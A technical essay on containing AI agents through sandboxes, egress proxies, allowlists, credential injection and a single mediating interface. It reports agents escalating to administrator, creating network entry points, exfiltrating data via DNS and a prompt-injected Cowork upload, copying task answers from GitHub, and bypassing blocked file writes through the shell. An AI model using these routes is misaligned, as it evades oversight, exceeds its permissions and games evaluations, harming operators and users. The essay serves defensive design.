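The alert came from another burst of activity inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found secret key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's cache. They used it to become administrators again, so agents running one model had obtained a stolen key from agents running another through shared storage. In the same run, agents obtained cloud credentials and used them to create public entry points to OpenAI's network, which may have exposed some internal systems. Because agents can create connections this way, a map of permitted connections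 is reliable only if they are prevented from adding new ones.

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that agents have kept looking for other routes, and that one at OpenAI used name lookups to contact an outside chatbot in September 2026.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI first responded by moving every workload in the affected environment into microVMs and initially denying them all outbound access. It eventually removed Artifactory from the environment too. The longer-term design allows some connections again, but high-risk workloads may have neither direct internet access nor "transitive" access, which passes through other systems. OpenAI enforces this with technical controls.

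High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine sandbox behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the whole cluster. Both limit which internal and external destinations the code can reach. If an agent escapes its virtual machine and defeats the controls there, the cluster's controls should still block it. OpenAI has also added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, which addresses the entry points that agents created on 19 July.

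Two layers help much less if a single failure can disable both. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1,000,000. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that an agent steals an administrator's credential that controls both layers, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times higher. These numbers are invented, but the agents did obtain credentials for OpenAI's cloud identity and secrets systems in July. The layers need separate credentials and, ideally, different software.

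The layers also cannot protect against a flaw in a service that both allow. High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service when a specific task needs it, so that service is in much the same position as Artifactory. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain reachable. Other research workloads can fetch live content through the cached service, but only case by case. Each exception restores a path to the internet, so the service has to withstand attack.

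Blocking internet access does not necessarily stop runs from communicating with each other. If two sandboxes can read and write to the same store, they can exchange messages through it. Giving each run its own copy of the store, or a read-only one, would prevent this. In a related step, Anthropic has retired shared internal services as part of a wider security effort that began in April 2026. It has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

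### Working without live access

Agents often need packages, data or web pages from outside. An operator can supply many of these without a live connection by fetching them before the attempt starts. If the agent can trigger a request to an outside server, data can leave in that request. Having a person or a separate program choose the material in advance prevents this, because the agent's behaviour cannot then affect what is sent.

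A frozen package snapshot is a copy of a package collection as it stood on a certain date. It makes attempts easier to repeat, since every run gets the same versions, and it keeps out malicious packages published later. But an agent can't install anything the operator left out, and an old snapshot lacks recent security fixes, which may leave known flaws inside the sandbox. Each refresh can also bring in a malicious package, so somebody has to check the new material. A large collection takes up a lot of storage, although many sandboxes can share one read-only copy.

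Datasets, documents and code repositories can be preloaded in the same way. Preloading would have supplied the files that the agents in May were looking for. The main drawback is that somebody has to work out what each task needs, including files its instructions mention only in passing. With thousands of automatically generated tasks, some files will probably be missing.

Removing the network without supplying the files a task needs can spoil the task and also weaken containment, because it can give the agent more reason to test the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible, and it asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable. OpenAI likewise found that tasks no model had solved were a major reason for agents to probe their sandboxes. Preloading the files is therefore part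 of the safety work, though the risk doesn't justify restoring the connection.

An agent without network access can still read documentation or do research using cached web pages. To keep the agent isolated, the cache has to return an error when a page is missing. If it fetches the page instead, the agent can send data out in the address it requests. Fetching on demand can also let separate runs communicate, since one run can cause a page to be stored and another can check whether it is there. An operator can avoid both problems by filling the cache in advance and making it read-only.

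Stored pages are a poor substitute for the live web in some tasks. They cannot show today's news, and an agent cannot log in, submit a form or run a new search unless the operator builds a simulation of the site. If a task needs the live web, the operator has to allow some network access and restrict it, for example with an allowlist.

Anthropic tightened its policy on internet access in evaluations during 2026. In August, it still allowed access for cybersecurity evaluations that needed it, if it could reliably detect and halt runs that went out of scope. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, described Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It has since turned off live internet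 access for its internal tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the cut covers all evaluations and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Until then, tests of web research have to use stored or simulated pages, and a model that behaves well on those may behave differently on the live web.

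## Permitted connections and the authority they grant

Many tasks need live contact with an outside service. An agent may have to clone a repository, query a database or upload its result, and stored copies cannot replace all of these. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents in 147 environments and switched off the network where they could, but some tasks still required downloading packages or pre-trained models. The usual compromise is an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations or operations. An egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles its outgoing traffic, refuses anything not on the list.

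### How an egress proxy handles a request

Suppose a program in the sandbox wants to download a package from pypi.org, the public registry for Python. In simedw's system, where the proxy is the only permitted destination, the program has to ask it for a connection. Its request contains the name pypi.org, a port number and a short-lived token that identifies the run. The proxy then takes these steps:

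1. It verifies the token, which records whose agent this is and what the run may do.
2. It looks for pypi.org on the run's allowlist.
3. It finds the numerical address behind the name, and refuses private and local addresses.
4. It connects to the exact address it has just checked, so a later change to the name's records cannot redirect the traffic.
5. It passes data between the program and the site, and logs the connection.

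If a check fails, the proxy refuses the connection. The proxy that Zarov and colleagues use immediately returns an error with the reason, so tools do not hang waiting for a reply. An egress proxy handles only network traffic, so an action such as deleting a local file needs a separate check.

A firewall could enforce a list of numerical addresses without a proxy. However, outside services change their addresses, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on computing clusters, calls for rules based on names. One address may also serve many unrelated sites. Address rules are still useful for private systems whose addresses rarely change.

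Some software cannot use a proxy of this kind. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers and the remote login program ssh ignore the proxy settings, so they cannot connect even to an allowed host. Anthropic suggests running such commands outside the sandbox, but this removes their file limits as well as their network limits.

A list of allowed domains does not always block every other domain. In Claude Code, the list is empty by default, and the user decides whether to allow each new host. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy lets unlisted hosts through unless the user or an administrator has turned on a stricter setting. The list also doesn't cover Claude Code's own web-fetching tool, which follows separate permission rules.

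### What the proxy can see

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind https addresses. A proxy that does not decrypt this traffic can read the requested host name and port and measure the timing and volume of the data, but the traffic does not reveal which page the program requests, whether the program is reading or writing, which account it uses or what it sends. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes this kind of filtering at the cloud company Vercel, whose sandbox firewall reads the host name from the unencrypted start of the connection, checks it and passes the rest through without decrypting it.

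The code in the sandbox supplies the host name, and that code may be hostile. Anthropic warns that such code may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one. Claude Code's proxy has this weakness by default because it does not decrypt traffic.

A decrypting proxy keeps two encrypted connections, one with the program and one with the real site. It presents the program with its own certificate for pypi.org. The program accepts this certificate because the operator has configured the sandbox to trust the authority that issued it. The proxy can then read each request in plain text and refuse it, change it or pass it on.

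Decryption takes some work to set up. simedw had to configure five certificate settings because programming languages and tools look for certificates in different places. If an operator misses a setting, some program will report an error, and an agent may respond by turning off certificate checks. That doesn't necessarily defeat the sandbox, but the agent may also turn off the checks in code it writes for the user. Some programs also accept only one particular certificate and will reject the proxy's.

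The proxy's memory also contains any passwords and private data in the traffic it decrypts. Vercel limits this exposure by decrypting traffic only when a rule requires it. Each sandbox has its own certificate authority, which Vercel discards when the sandbox stops.

### What an allowed address permits

Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reported in January that the security company PromptArmor had found a way to get files out of Claude Cowork. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API address because the product needs it to contact the model. In PromptArmor's demonstration, hidden instructions in a workspace file led Claude to upload the user's other files to Anthropic with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, and the files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

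The virtual machine had worked as intended. The mistake was assuming that an address is safe if a trusted company runs it. Anthropic's service stores files for many customers, and an attacker can be one of them. According to Anthropic, the model's own safeguards could not help because there was nothing unusual to detect, as in a phishing exercise the company ran that February.

Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function reachable at that address, whereas it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. The new view seems right, because a proxy that checks only the name cannot allow one function at an address and refuse another. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of what a list permits. One entry for a service where anyone can open an account and store files may give the agent more capability than fifty entries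 for sites that only publish documentation. A grant can also grow without any change to the list if the service adds functions.

Allowlists for coding agents tend to be broad. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of how coding agents behave under restrictions, used a list of 205 domains in its "high" security setting, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. Docker warns that its default list contains wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services other than AI models. An operator could ask, for each entry, who else can read what an agent writes there. The operator should also ask what the service itself can contact, since OpenAI's package service gave agents a route to the internet.

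An allowed connection can let an agent copy the answer to a task, even if no data leaves the sandbox. In one set of coding tasks, Zarov and colleagues had agents repair faults in real software projects. The project's history had contained the correct repair, so the researchers removed it. A later audit found that 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project or the repair from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the others. The agents chose whether to fetch, so this was not a controlled comparison, but copying is the obvious explanation for such a large gap. In another set of tasks, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from network fetches. Training on such scores rewards a model for finding the answer online.

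Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic says the check has to be inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But a proxy on the user's computer could also tell which virtual machine sent a request, and it would be harder to tamper with if an agent became administrator inside the virtual machine.

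OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, keeps the model provider off the allowlist. Programs send model requests to a special local address, and a gateway outside the sandbox adds the API key and forwards them. *OpenShell Security Best Practices* advises operators against also allowlisting the provider's real address, because code in the sandbox could then contact it directly with a stolen key.

### Narrower rules

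A decrypting proxy can apply rules to each web request based on its method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting something, and its path, the part of the address after the host name. Rules can also depend on the account the request uses or the program that made it.

| What the rule restricts | Example | What it adds | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Only GitHub's API | Blocks other hosts | Every function at that host |
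| Method | Only GET | Blocks most changes to stored data | Reading anything the account can read |
| Path | Only one project | Blocks the host's other projects | Any action on that project |
| Account | Only the session's own token | Blocks uploads to a stranger's account | Misuse of the user's account |
| Calling program | Only pip may contact pypi.org | Blocks other programs from using the address | Misuse of pip |

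A method rule that allows only GET requests prevents changes only if the service treats GET as read-only, as most services do. An agent can still put data in the URL it requests, although usually only the service's operator will receive that data.

Path rules have to suit the task. Zarov and colleagues let agents download packages and trained models but blocked datasets on Hugging Face. For tasks in the programming language Go, they found that the public package service also supplied later versions of the project the agents were repairing, and that copies under other owners' names included the same versions. A standard allowlist for Go developers would therefore have let the agents download the answer. The proxy applies its rules in order, so the researchers put rules blocking all these versions before the general permission for Go packages.

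Path rules are easy to get slightly wrong. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* gives an example rule that permits POST requests to `/repos/*/issues` on GitHub, where the asterisk stands for one part of the path. GitHub's path for opening an issue has two parts in that position, the owner and the project, so the rule would block the request it seems meant to allow. This mistake is annoying but safe, whereas a rule that permitted too much might go unnoticed.

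OpenShell also limits which destinations each program may contact. In an example from NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces per-binary network restrictions* (2026), the package installer pip may contact PyPI and the program `claude` may contact GitHub's API, but neither may contact the other's destination. OpenShell's proxy gets the calling program's path from the operating system's kernel rather than from the program itself. It also checks which programs started the caller. The first time a program connects, the proxy computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program's file. If the file changes later in the session, the hash no longer matches and the proxy refuses the connection.

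This pairing stops a malicious script from opening its own connection to an address that only pip needs. It helps much less when the permitted program is general-purpose, such as the download tool curl, because the agent can choose what curl sends. The fingerprint cannot show that the file was sound when the proxy first recorded it. NVIDIA warns that a broad wildcard in the list of programs defeats the pairing.

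Rules can also be short programs. *httpjail* (Willison, 2025) describes an experimental tool that can test each request against a JavaScript expression, which is more flexible than a fixed list. But the tool permits all DNS traffic by default, so code can still send data out through name lookups.

OpenShell's method and path rules start in audit mode, in which the proxy logs a violation but still forwards the request. The proxy blocks violations only after someone switches the rules to enforcement. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to find mistakes in the rules before they interrupt the agent's work.

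Permissions can change during an attempt. Zarov and colleagues allowed broader access during environment setup, then applied stricter rules before the agent's first command. Their proxy closes every connection opened under the old rules before the agent can start. OpenShell applies new rules to the next web request it inspects, but it does not interrupt a raw stream that is already open, so the stream can continue under the old permission. In Claude Code's auto mode, an approved list of extra hosts applies to a single command and expires when it finishes.

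### Adding credentials outside the sandbox

Outside services often require a key, which should stay out of the sandbox. With credential injection, the sandbox contains only a placeholder. When a program sends a request with the placeholder, the proxy checks it, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends this pattern, and Docker and Vercel use it in their sandboxes.

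Anthropic's hosted agents use a vault for the same purpose. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a version in which the agent presents a reference to a stored credential, and the vault may return a short-lived token for one call instead of making the call itself. An operator can cut off the agent by cancelling the reference, without replacing the underlying key.

The main benefit of giving the agent a placeholder is that it cannot take the real key out of the sandbox, and a copied placeholder is useless anywhere else. An attacker who copies an ordinary key can keep using it long after the sandbox has closed, so a brief prompt injection can lead to lasting control of an account.

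The operator still has to limit where the proxy sends the real key. In Claude Code, a user can name the hosts that may receive it. If the user names none, the proxy inserts the key in requests to every host on the allowlist. An agent could then have the key sent to any of those hosts, so a long allowlist can undo much of the protection.

Injection also does not stop an agent from misusing the key through the proxy. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extraction, in which an attacker obtains the secret, from misuse, in which the attacker causes an action the user did not authorise. For example, when a developer's computer has an SSH agent, a program that holds login keys and signs requests with them, Docker makes it available inside its sandbox. The private keys stay on the host, but code in the sandbox can still request signatures.

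This is an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority for the wrong party. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller, but it has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email. An injecting proxy has the same weakness because it adds the key to any request that satisfies its rules.

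Narrow rules and narrow credentials reduce how much an agent can misuse a permitted connection. For Claude Code on the web, Anthropic uses a Git proxy that adds the user's real GitHub token only after checking that the agent is pushing to the configured branch. An agent that follows a malicious instruction can still push bad code to that branch, but it cannot use the token to overwrite another branch.

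*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the same idea to chains of agents. A small program outside the model issues short-lived tokens, and no agent can pass on more permissions than it has. In the paper's tests, this program blocked all four kinds of attack that succeeded without it, including token theft and a confused deputy. The same researchers designed the defence and the test scenarios, so the result is better evidence that the defence works as designed than that it would stop a determined attacker. A hijacked agent can still do whatever its own token permits.

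Yu and colleagues go further and tie each authorisation to one exact operation. The agent proposes the operation, the user approves it with a device such as a security key, and a separate program performs it with the secret. They compared their design with ten other approaches and found that none of the ten fully tied authorisation to a single operation, though they did the rating themselves. Their software adds less than a millisecond per call. The larger burden is on the user's attention, which tends to fade as prompts accumulate, as it did in Claude Code, so this kind of approval seems best reserved for rare and serious actions, such as payments.

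### Trusting the proxy

An egress proxy decides which data can leave the sandbox and may hold every key the sandbox is not allowed to contain, so a bug in it can be as serious as a bug in the hypervisor. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's filter that could let data reach unapproved destinations. The flaw is good evidence that the filter belongs in the trusted computing base.

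Anthropic found that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp had been dependable across its products, while its own allowlist proxy had failed, and it advises caution with custom components. Building on an established proxy is sensible, and simedw does so with the open-source mitmproxy. But an established proxy enforcing the same list would not have prevented the Cowork leak, because the list permitted the upload.

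## One interface for every action

The mediator, the single interface for every model request and tool call, also has to check actions that an egress proxy never handles, such as starting a program. More than fifty years ago, operating-system designers worked out what such an interface requires.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that an expert panel thought no commercial system could withstand a hostile user with legitimate access.

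The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson adds that any programs exempt from the checks become part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and small.

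Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware did not check every access. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it.

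Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used what is now the usual name for the requirement to check every access, complete mediation. They stressed that it applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also skeptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since.

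An agent is a lot like Anderson's hostile user, since it has legitimate access and can write and run programs. But Anderson assumed that the system could always identify the user behind a request. A mediator can verify which agent sent a request, but once the agent has read a stranger's email, the mediator cannot establish whose wishes the request reflects.

### The three requirements applied to an agent

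The hardest requirement to meet is probably that the interface run on every access, because agents can do the same thing in many ways. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in containers with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls, so the result depended only on the harness. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the workspace even in the mode that skips approvals, but a shell command wrote to the same path. When a real model issued the calls, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

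Network checks had the same gap. The page-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host they were contacting, but a shell command reached an internal host under all three harnesses. The checks were built into individual tools, so an agent could avoid a check by using another tool. Some of the products have broader limits in their ordinary modes. Codex CLI, for example, normally uses a kernel sandbox that also applies to the shell.

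A tamper-proof mediator has to run where the agent cannot change it. Li and colleagues found that each of the three agents, in the mode that skips approvals, could write to its own settings file, though they did not test whether the product then adopted the change. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a cleaner arrangement, in which a mediator called ARM runs as a separate process and the agent has no means of editing ARM's rules. A separate process on the same machine is still exposed if the agent gains administrator access there, so the mediator should run outside the agent's virtual machine.

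The size requirement rules out a language model as the final check, because nobody can analyse one completely. A scope check can be tiny. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function g that returns 1 if a proposed call's target is on the authorised list and 0 otherwise. The mediator executes the call only if g returns 1. A hijacked model can propose any call, but it cannot alter g, so the probability that an out-of-scope call executes is zero. If the same rule exists only in the prompt, the probability is at least the success rate of prompt injection against that model.

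That zero depends on g being correct and on tools having no other route to execution. Formal proof can help with correctness. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose central functions have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proofs do not cover the path from the monitor's decision to the tool, so the operator has to protect that path separately.

### A mediated call, step by step

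Noumi and colleagues built Inspectra, a platform whose agents look for security flaws in systems with the owner's permission, and published the procedure that its mediator follows for each call. Suppose an agent asks to run a scanner on `staging.example.com`. The operator has authorised that host and allows the scanner 30 minutes per call and 60 minutes per session, of which the agent has used 45. With one addition, the inspection in step 6, the procedure is as follows:

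1. **Log the request.** The mediator records the tool, its arguments, the target and the time.
2. **Check the scope.** If the target is not on the authorised list, the mediator refuses the call as out of scope.
3. **Check the budget.** If the session has no time left, the mediator refuses. Here 15 minutes remain.
4. **Validate the arguments.** The mediator cleans them and rejects any that name a second target.
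5. **Execute with a deadline.** The limit is the smaller of the per-call cap and the time remaining, so the scanner gets 15 minutes.
6. **Inspect the result.** A filter looks for injected instructions or data that the agent should not receive.
7. **Log the outcome.** The entry includes a fingerprint of the result, the time taken and the new session total.
8. **Return the result or a typed refusal.** The mediator labels a result as data, so that the harness does not present it to the model as an instruction.

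The mediator has to write the first log entry before it does anything else, because any later step may crash. An operator who finds a request with no matching outcome then knows that the action may have happened. If the mediator wrote only one entry at the end, a call that crashed it after deleting a database would not appear in the log.

Steps 2 to 4 all come before execution, so if they have no side effects, their order does not change whether the call runs. In ARM, for instance, a refusal by any check stops the call. The order does affect what a call can reach before it is refused. Validation may involve parsing complicated text written by an attacker, or looking up the target to see whether it exists. Running the scope check first refuses calls to forbidden targets before validation begins.

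An early scope check also limits what an agent can learn from being refused, the kind of leak that *Causality Laundering* investigates. If a mediator looked for a file before checking permission, it would answer "no such file" for some forbidden paths and "not allowed" for others, and the agent could work out which private files exist. A mediator that checks permission first gives the same answer for every forbidden path.

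A scope check that runs before validation covers only the declared target, so it can miss another target inside the tool's arguments, such as a second web address. Noumi and colleagues therefore reject such arguments in step 4. Cleaning an argument can also change its meaning. If cleaning could alter the target, the mediator would have to repeat the scope check on the final version, because the tool must receive the same values that the mediator approved.

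A typed refusal gives its reason in a fixed form that a program can read. The harness can then stop an attempt that has run out of time but let the agent correct a malformed argument. In the published procedure, a refused call returns immediately, without an outcome entry, so the log contains only the request, just as it would after a crash. Logging the refusal before returning it would be a small change that fixes this.

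The deadline can also make results misleading. A scan that stops after 15 minutes and reports no flaws may have run out of time before finding any. Inspectra marks such a result as limited by time.

The inspection in step 6 is less reliable than the other checks. Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork through proxies that can inspect results before the model receives them, and says a small, fast model can do the inspection. It accepts the delay this adds because a later review may find nothing wrong. If a poisoned result has led the agent to leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. The filter will miss some attacks, so the scope check still has to limit what a misled agent can do next.

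### What each point of observation records

An operator can observe an agent in three places. A model gateway sits between the harness and the model and records the text passing in each direction. A tool-call monitor sits between the harness and the tools. An effects monitor sits at the edge of the sandbox or in the kernel and records file and network operations.

Suppose an agent writes a script called `tidy.py` to remove duplicate files from a project, then requests the shell command `python tidy.py`. The script uses a package that, unknown to the user, also sends usage statistics to an outside server.

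| Where the operator observes | What the record contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model traffic | The user's request, the text of `tidy.py`, the command and the printed output | Whether the command ran as written, the package's code, and all file and network operations |
| Tool calls | The command, its folder, its duration, its exit status and the printed output | Which files the script deleted, and the package's connection |
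| Effects | Each deletion and the attempted connection | The user's request and the model's reason for running the script |

The model gateway's log has the most information about the agent's purpose but the least about what happened. In this case it contains the script because the model wrote it. If the script had come with the project and the model had never read it, the gateway would have recorded only its name.

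Monitoring an agent's effects is harder to evade because the effects don't depend on the tool that caused them. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts a monitor at the edge of a microVM that contains the whole agent. A tool call, a shell command and a script all reach the monitor as the same kind of event, such as a write to a certain path. The monitor doesn't need the agent's cooperation, so it also works with closed-source products and doesn't have to change whenever they do.

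Actions are harder to interpret from their effects than from tool calls. A payment tool receives the amount and payee as named arguments, so a rule applied there can refuse any payment over €100. At the edge of the sandbox, the same payment is a web request that the monitor must decrypt and interpret. Some effects also look identical whether the action behind them is honest or not.

Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets up a repository by following an online guide whose instructions include installing a Git hook. Many projects need hooks, so refusing the write would break legitimate work, but this hook might be malicious. KAIROS can postpone the decision by applying the write to a copy that only the agent can use and letting the work continue. When the hook later tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the transmission, and a separate judge, by default a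 language model, discards the hook.

Postponement works only while an action is still reversible. The monitor can hold back a file change, or a message whose reply the agent doesn't need. But it has to decide at once on a request for a web page, because the agent cannot continue without the page.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, KAIROS reduced the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. A stricter version, which refused everything the written policy did not clearly allow, was about equally secure but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The judge therefore helps mostly by letting the agent complete ordinary tasks. The researchers tested their own system, but they included an attacker who adapted to it.

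These figures assume that a hijacked agent does not encode data to disguise it. If it does, KAIROS still guarantees that every effect passes through the monitor, but not that the monitor can recognise harmful ones. That guarantee also assumes that there are no unmonitored channels, that the host and monitor work correctly, and that the model's provider is not helping the attacker. KAIROS treats traffic to the provider as internal. The Cowork leak is a reason for caution, because the files went to Anthropic's own service without Anthropic colluding. An operator who exempts the provider channel from monitoring needs another control on which account can be used over it.

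Limits that must hold against a hostile agent seem best enforced on its effects, while rules that depend on what an action means seem best enforced on tool calls. Model traffic is useful for counting tokens and reconstructing why the agent acted. A mediator can cover all three if it gives each tool call an identifier and attaches that identifier to the effects that follow. Background programs make this difficult because their effects may appear long after the call has ended.

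### Actions that miss the interface

In real products, some actions tend to bypass the mediator in a few recurring ways, even when the design diagram shows every action passing through it.

#### Child processes

A command can start other programs that outlive it. Li and colleagues asked each harness to stop a background task. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping tasks, while Codex CLI stopped them correctly. A tool-call log can therefore show that a task has ended while its program is still changing files. Limits on the sandbox still apply to such a program, and destroying the sandbox ends it.

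Subagents, which an agent starts to work on part of a task, raise a similar issue. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. Inheriting the parent's limits is better than escaping them, but a subagent that only has to summarise a document also inherits permissions it doesn't need. A mediator that identifies each subagent separately could withhold those permissions.

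#### Local tool servers

The mediator can check a request to a local tool server, such as an MCP server, but if the server runs on the host outside the sandbox, the mediator can't check what the server does next. ARM provides complete mediation for calls to the tool servers behind it because it is the only route to them. It doesn't mediate a harness's built-in shell unless the developer also puts the shell behind ARM.

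Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, in which 7.2% had ordinary software vulnerabilities and 5.5% had descriptions or other features that could carry hidden instructions to the model. A server can also pass a request to a program that someone has replaced. Pirch and colleagues found that even NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent in a sandbox, let trusted tool names point to untrusted programs. They recommend fixing the list of tools in advance and recording where each one came from. Running each server in its own sandbox would add a limit that does not depend on that list.

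#### Code that runs before the user agrees

Complete mediation failed at start-up when Claude Code read a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Rashidi reports two flaws of this kind in the US vulnerability database, with severity scores of 8.8 and 7.5 out of 10. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65.

Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same computer like requests from the internet. A further safeguard, based on Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for refusing by default, is to start the mediator first and have it permit nothing until it has loaded rules from a trusted place. A mistake in the start-up order is then more likely to cause an error than a breach.

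Resuming an old session is also a kind of start-up. Li and colleagues found that the three products did not carry the earlier permission mode into a resumed session, which is the safer choice. Claude Code did keep a scheduled task, but the task did not run during the test. A permission to schedule work may expire before the work is due, so the mediator should check again then.

#### Changes between check and use

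A time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw occurs when a program checks something and then relies on that check after the thing has changed. For example, someone may replace a symbolic link after a program has checked the path. Agents are more exposed to this flaw because a model may take several seconds, or several steps, to act on what it has read. A web page, for instance, can change after a browser agent decides to click a button but before it clicks.

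Rashidi describes a benchmark of 66 tasks for this problem. Together, rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and tools that combine the check with the action modestly reduced the share of runs with such a flaw, from 12% to 8%. Combining the check with the action seems the soundest of these measures because it removes the interval between them instead of relying on the model to be careful during it.

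Li and colleagues found that when another program edited a file an agent was working on, the models preserved that edit in all 99 valid runs, usually because they reread the file or only added to it. Claude Code's file-writing tool won't overwrite a file that has changed since the agent read it. The shell has no such check, so when an agent writes through the shell, preserving the other program's edit depends on the model's behavior.

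Approvals can also go out of date. Many clients read a tool server's description once and trust it from then on, although a remote server can change at any time. A mediator can store a fingerprint of the approved description and ask for a new approval if the description changes. Rashidi mentions a system called PORTICO, which cancels an agent's permissions as soon as the relevant subtask ends.

The mediator can have this flaw too. In the scanner example, it reads the session total before the scan and updates it afterwards. If two scans start together with 15 minutes left, each would get the full 15. Reserving the time before each scan starts prevents this. *Agenra* similarly deducts an approved attempt from the quota even if the tool fails or its outcome is unknown.

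#### Rules that nobody wrote

Complete mediation ensures that every action is checked, but the check can only apply the rules it has. Rashidi reports a test of whether agents take actions that nobody requested. When researchers removed the sentence stating the authorised scope from the prompt, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent had permission for all of those actions, so a mediator with the same permissions would have approved them. A written scope for each task, enforced by the mediator, would catch some of them. Catching the rest would depend on the model's judgement or on a reviewer.

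### The objections to a single interface

If every action passes through one program, that program can stop all work when it fails and slow all work when it is busy. It is also an obvious target for attack. These are serious objections, and Saltzer and Schroeder partly support them by advising designers to minimise any mechanism that all users share and depend on, because it can carry information between users.

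The usual alternative is a separate check in each tool, which is not obviously more reliable. Suppose each of ten tools has an independent 2% chance of a serious mistake in its check. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and an agent needs only one to get past the restrictions. These numbers are invented, but the tests of file tools and shells show the same pattern. A single check should be reviewed carefully, and this is easier to do than with many separate checks.

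A mediator that breaks should fail closed, refusing any call it cannot decide on. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure in the language models that review actions for Claude Code and Codex CLI, including malformed replies and dropped connections. Both products blocked the action all five times, though only after one to three minutes of retries. Failing closed lets anyone who can crash the mediator halt the agents, but for most work a halted agent does much less harm than an unchecked one. An agent that operates physical equipment is an exception, and it needs a safe state to return to when its requests go unanswered.

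Running several copies of the mediator reduces downtime. Noumi and colleagues do the arithmetic for model providers, and it applies equally to mediators. A service that is down for 18 days a year is available about 95.1% of the time. If two such services fail independently, at least one is available about 99.76% of the time. Identical copies do not fail independently, because they contain the same bugs. Replication therefore helps with broken hardware and crashes but not with a flaw that an attacker has found. The copies also have to share one count of each budget, or an agent could use its full allowance at each copy.

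Mediation usually adds little delay. KAIROS adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation it checks and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. Hempel and colleagues point out that this is negligible compared with a model's response time. But a single build command that performs 10,000 checked file operations one after another would take 19 seconds longer. Keeping temporary build files inside the sandbox avoids much of this delay, because KAIROS does not check operations on them.

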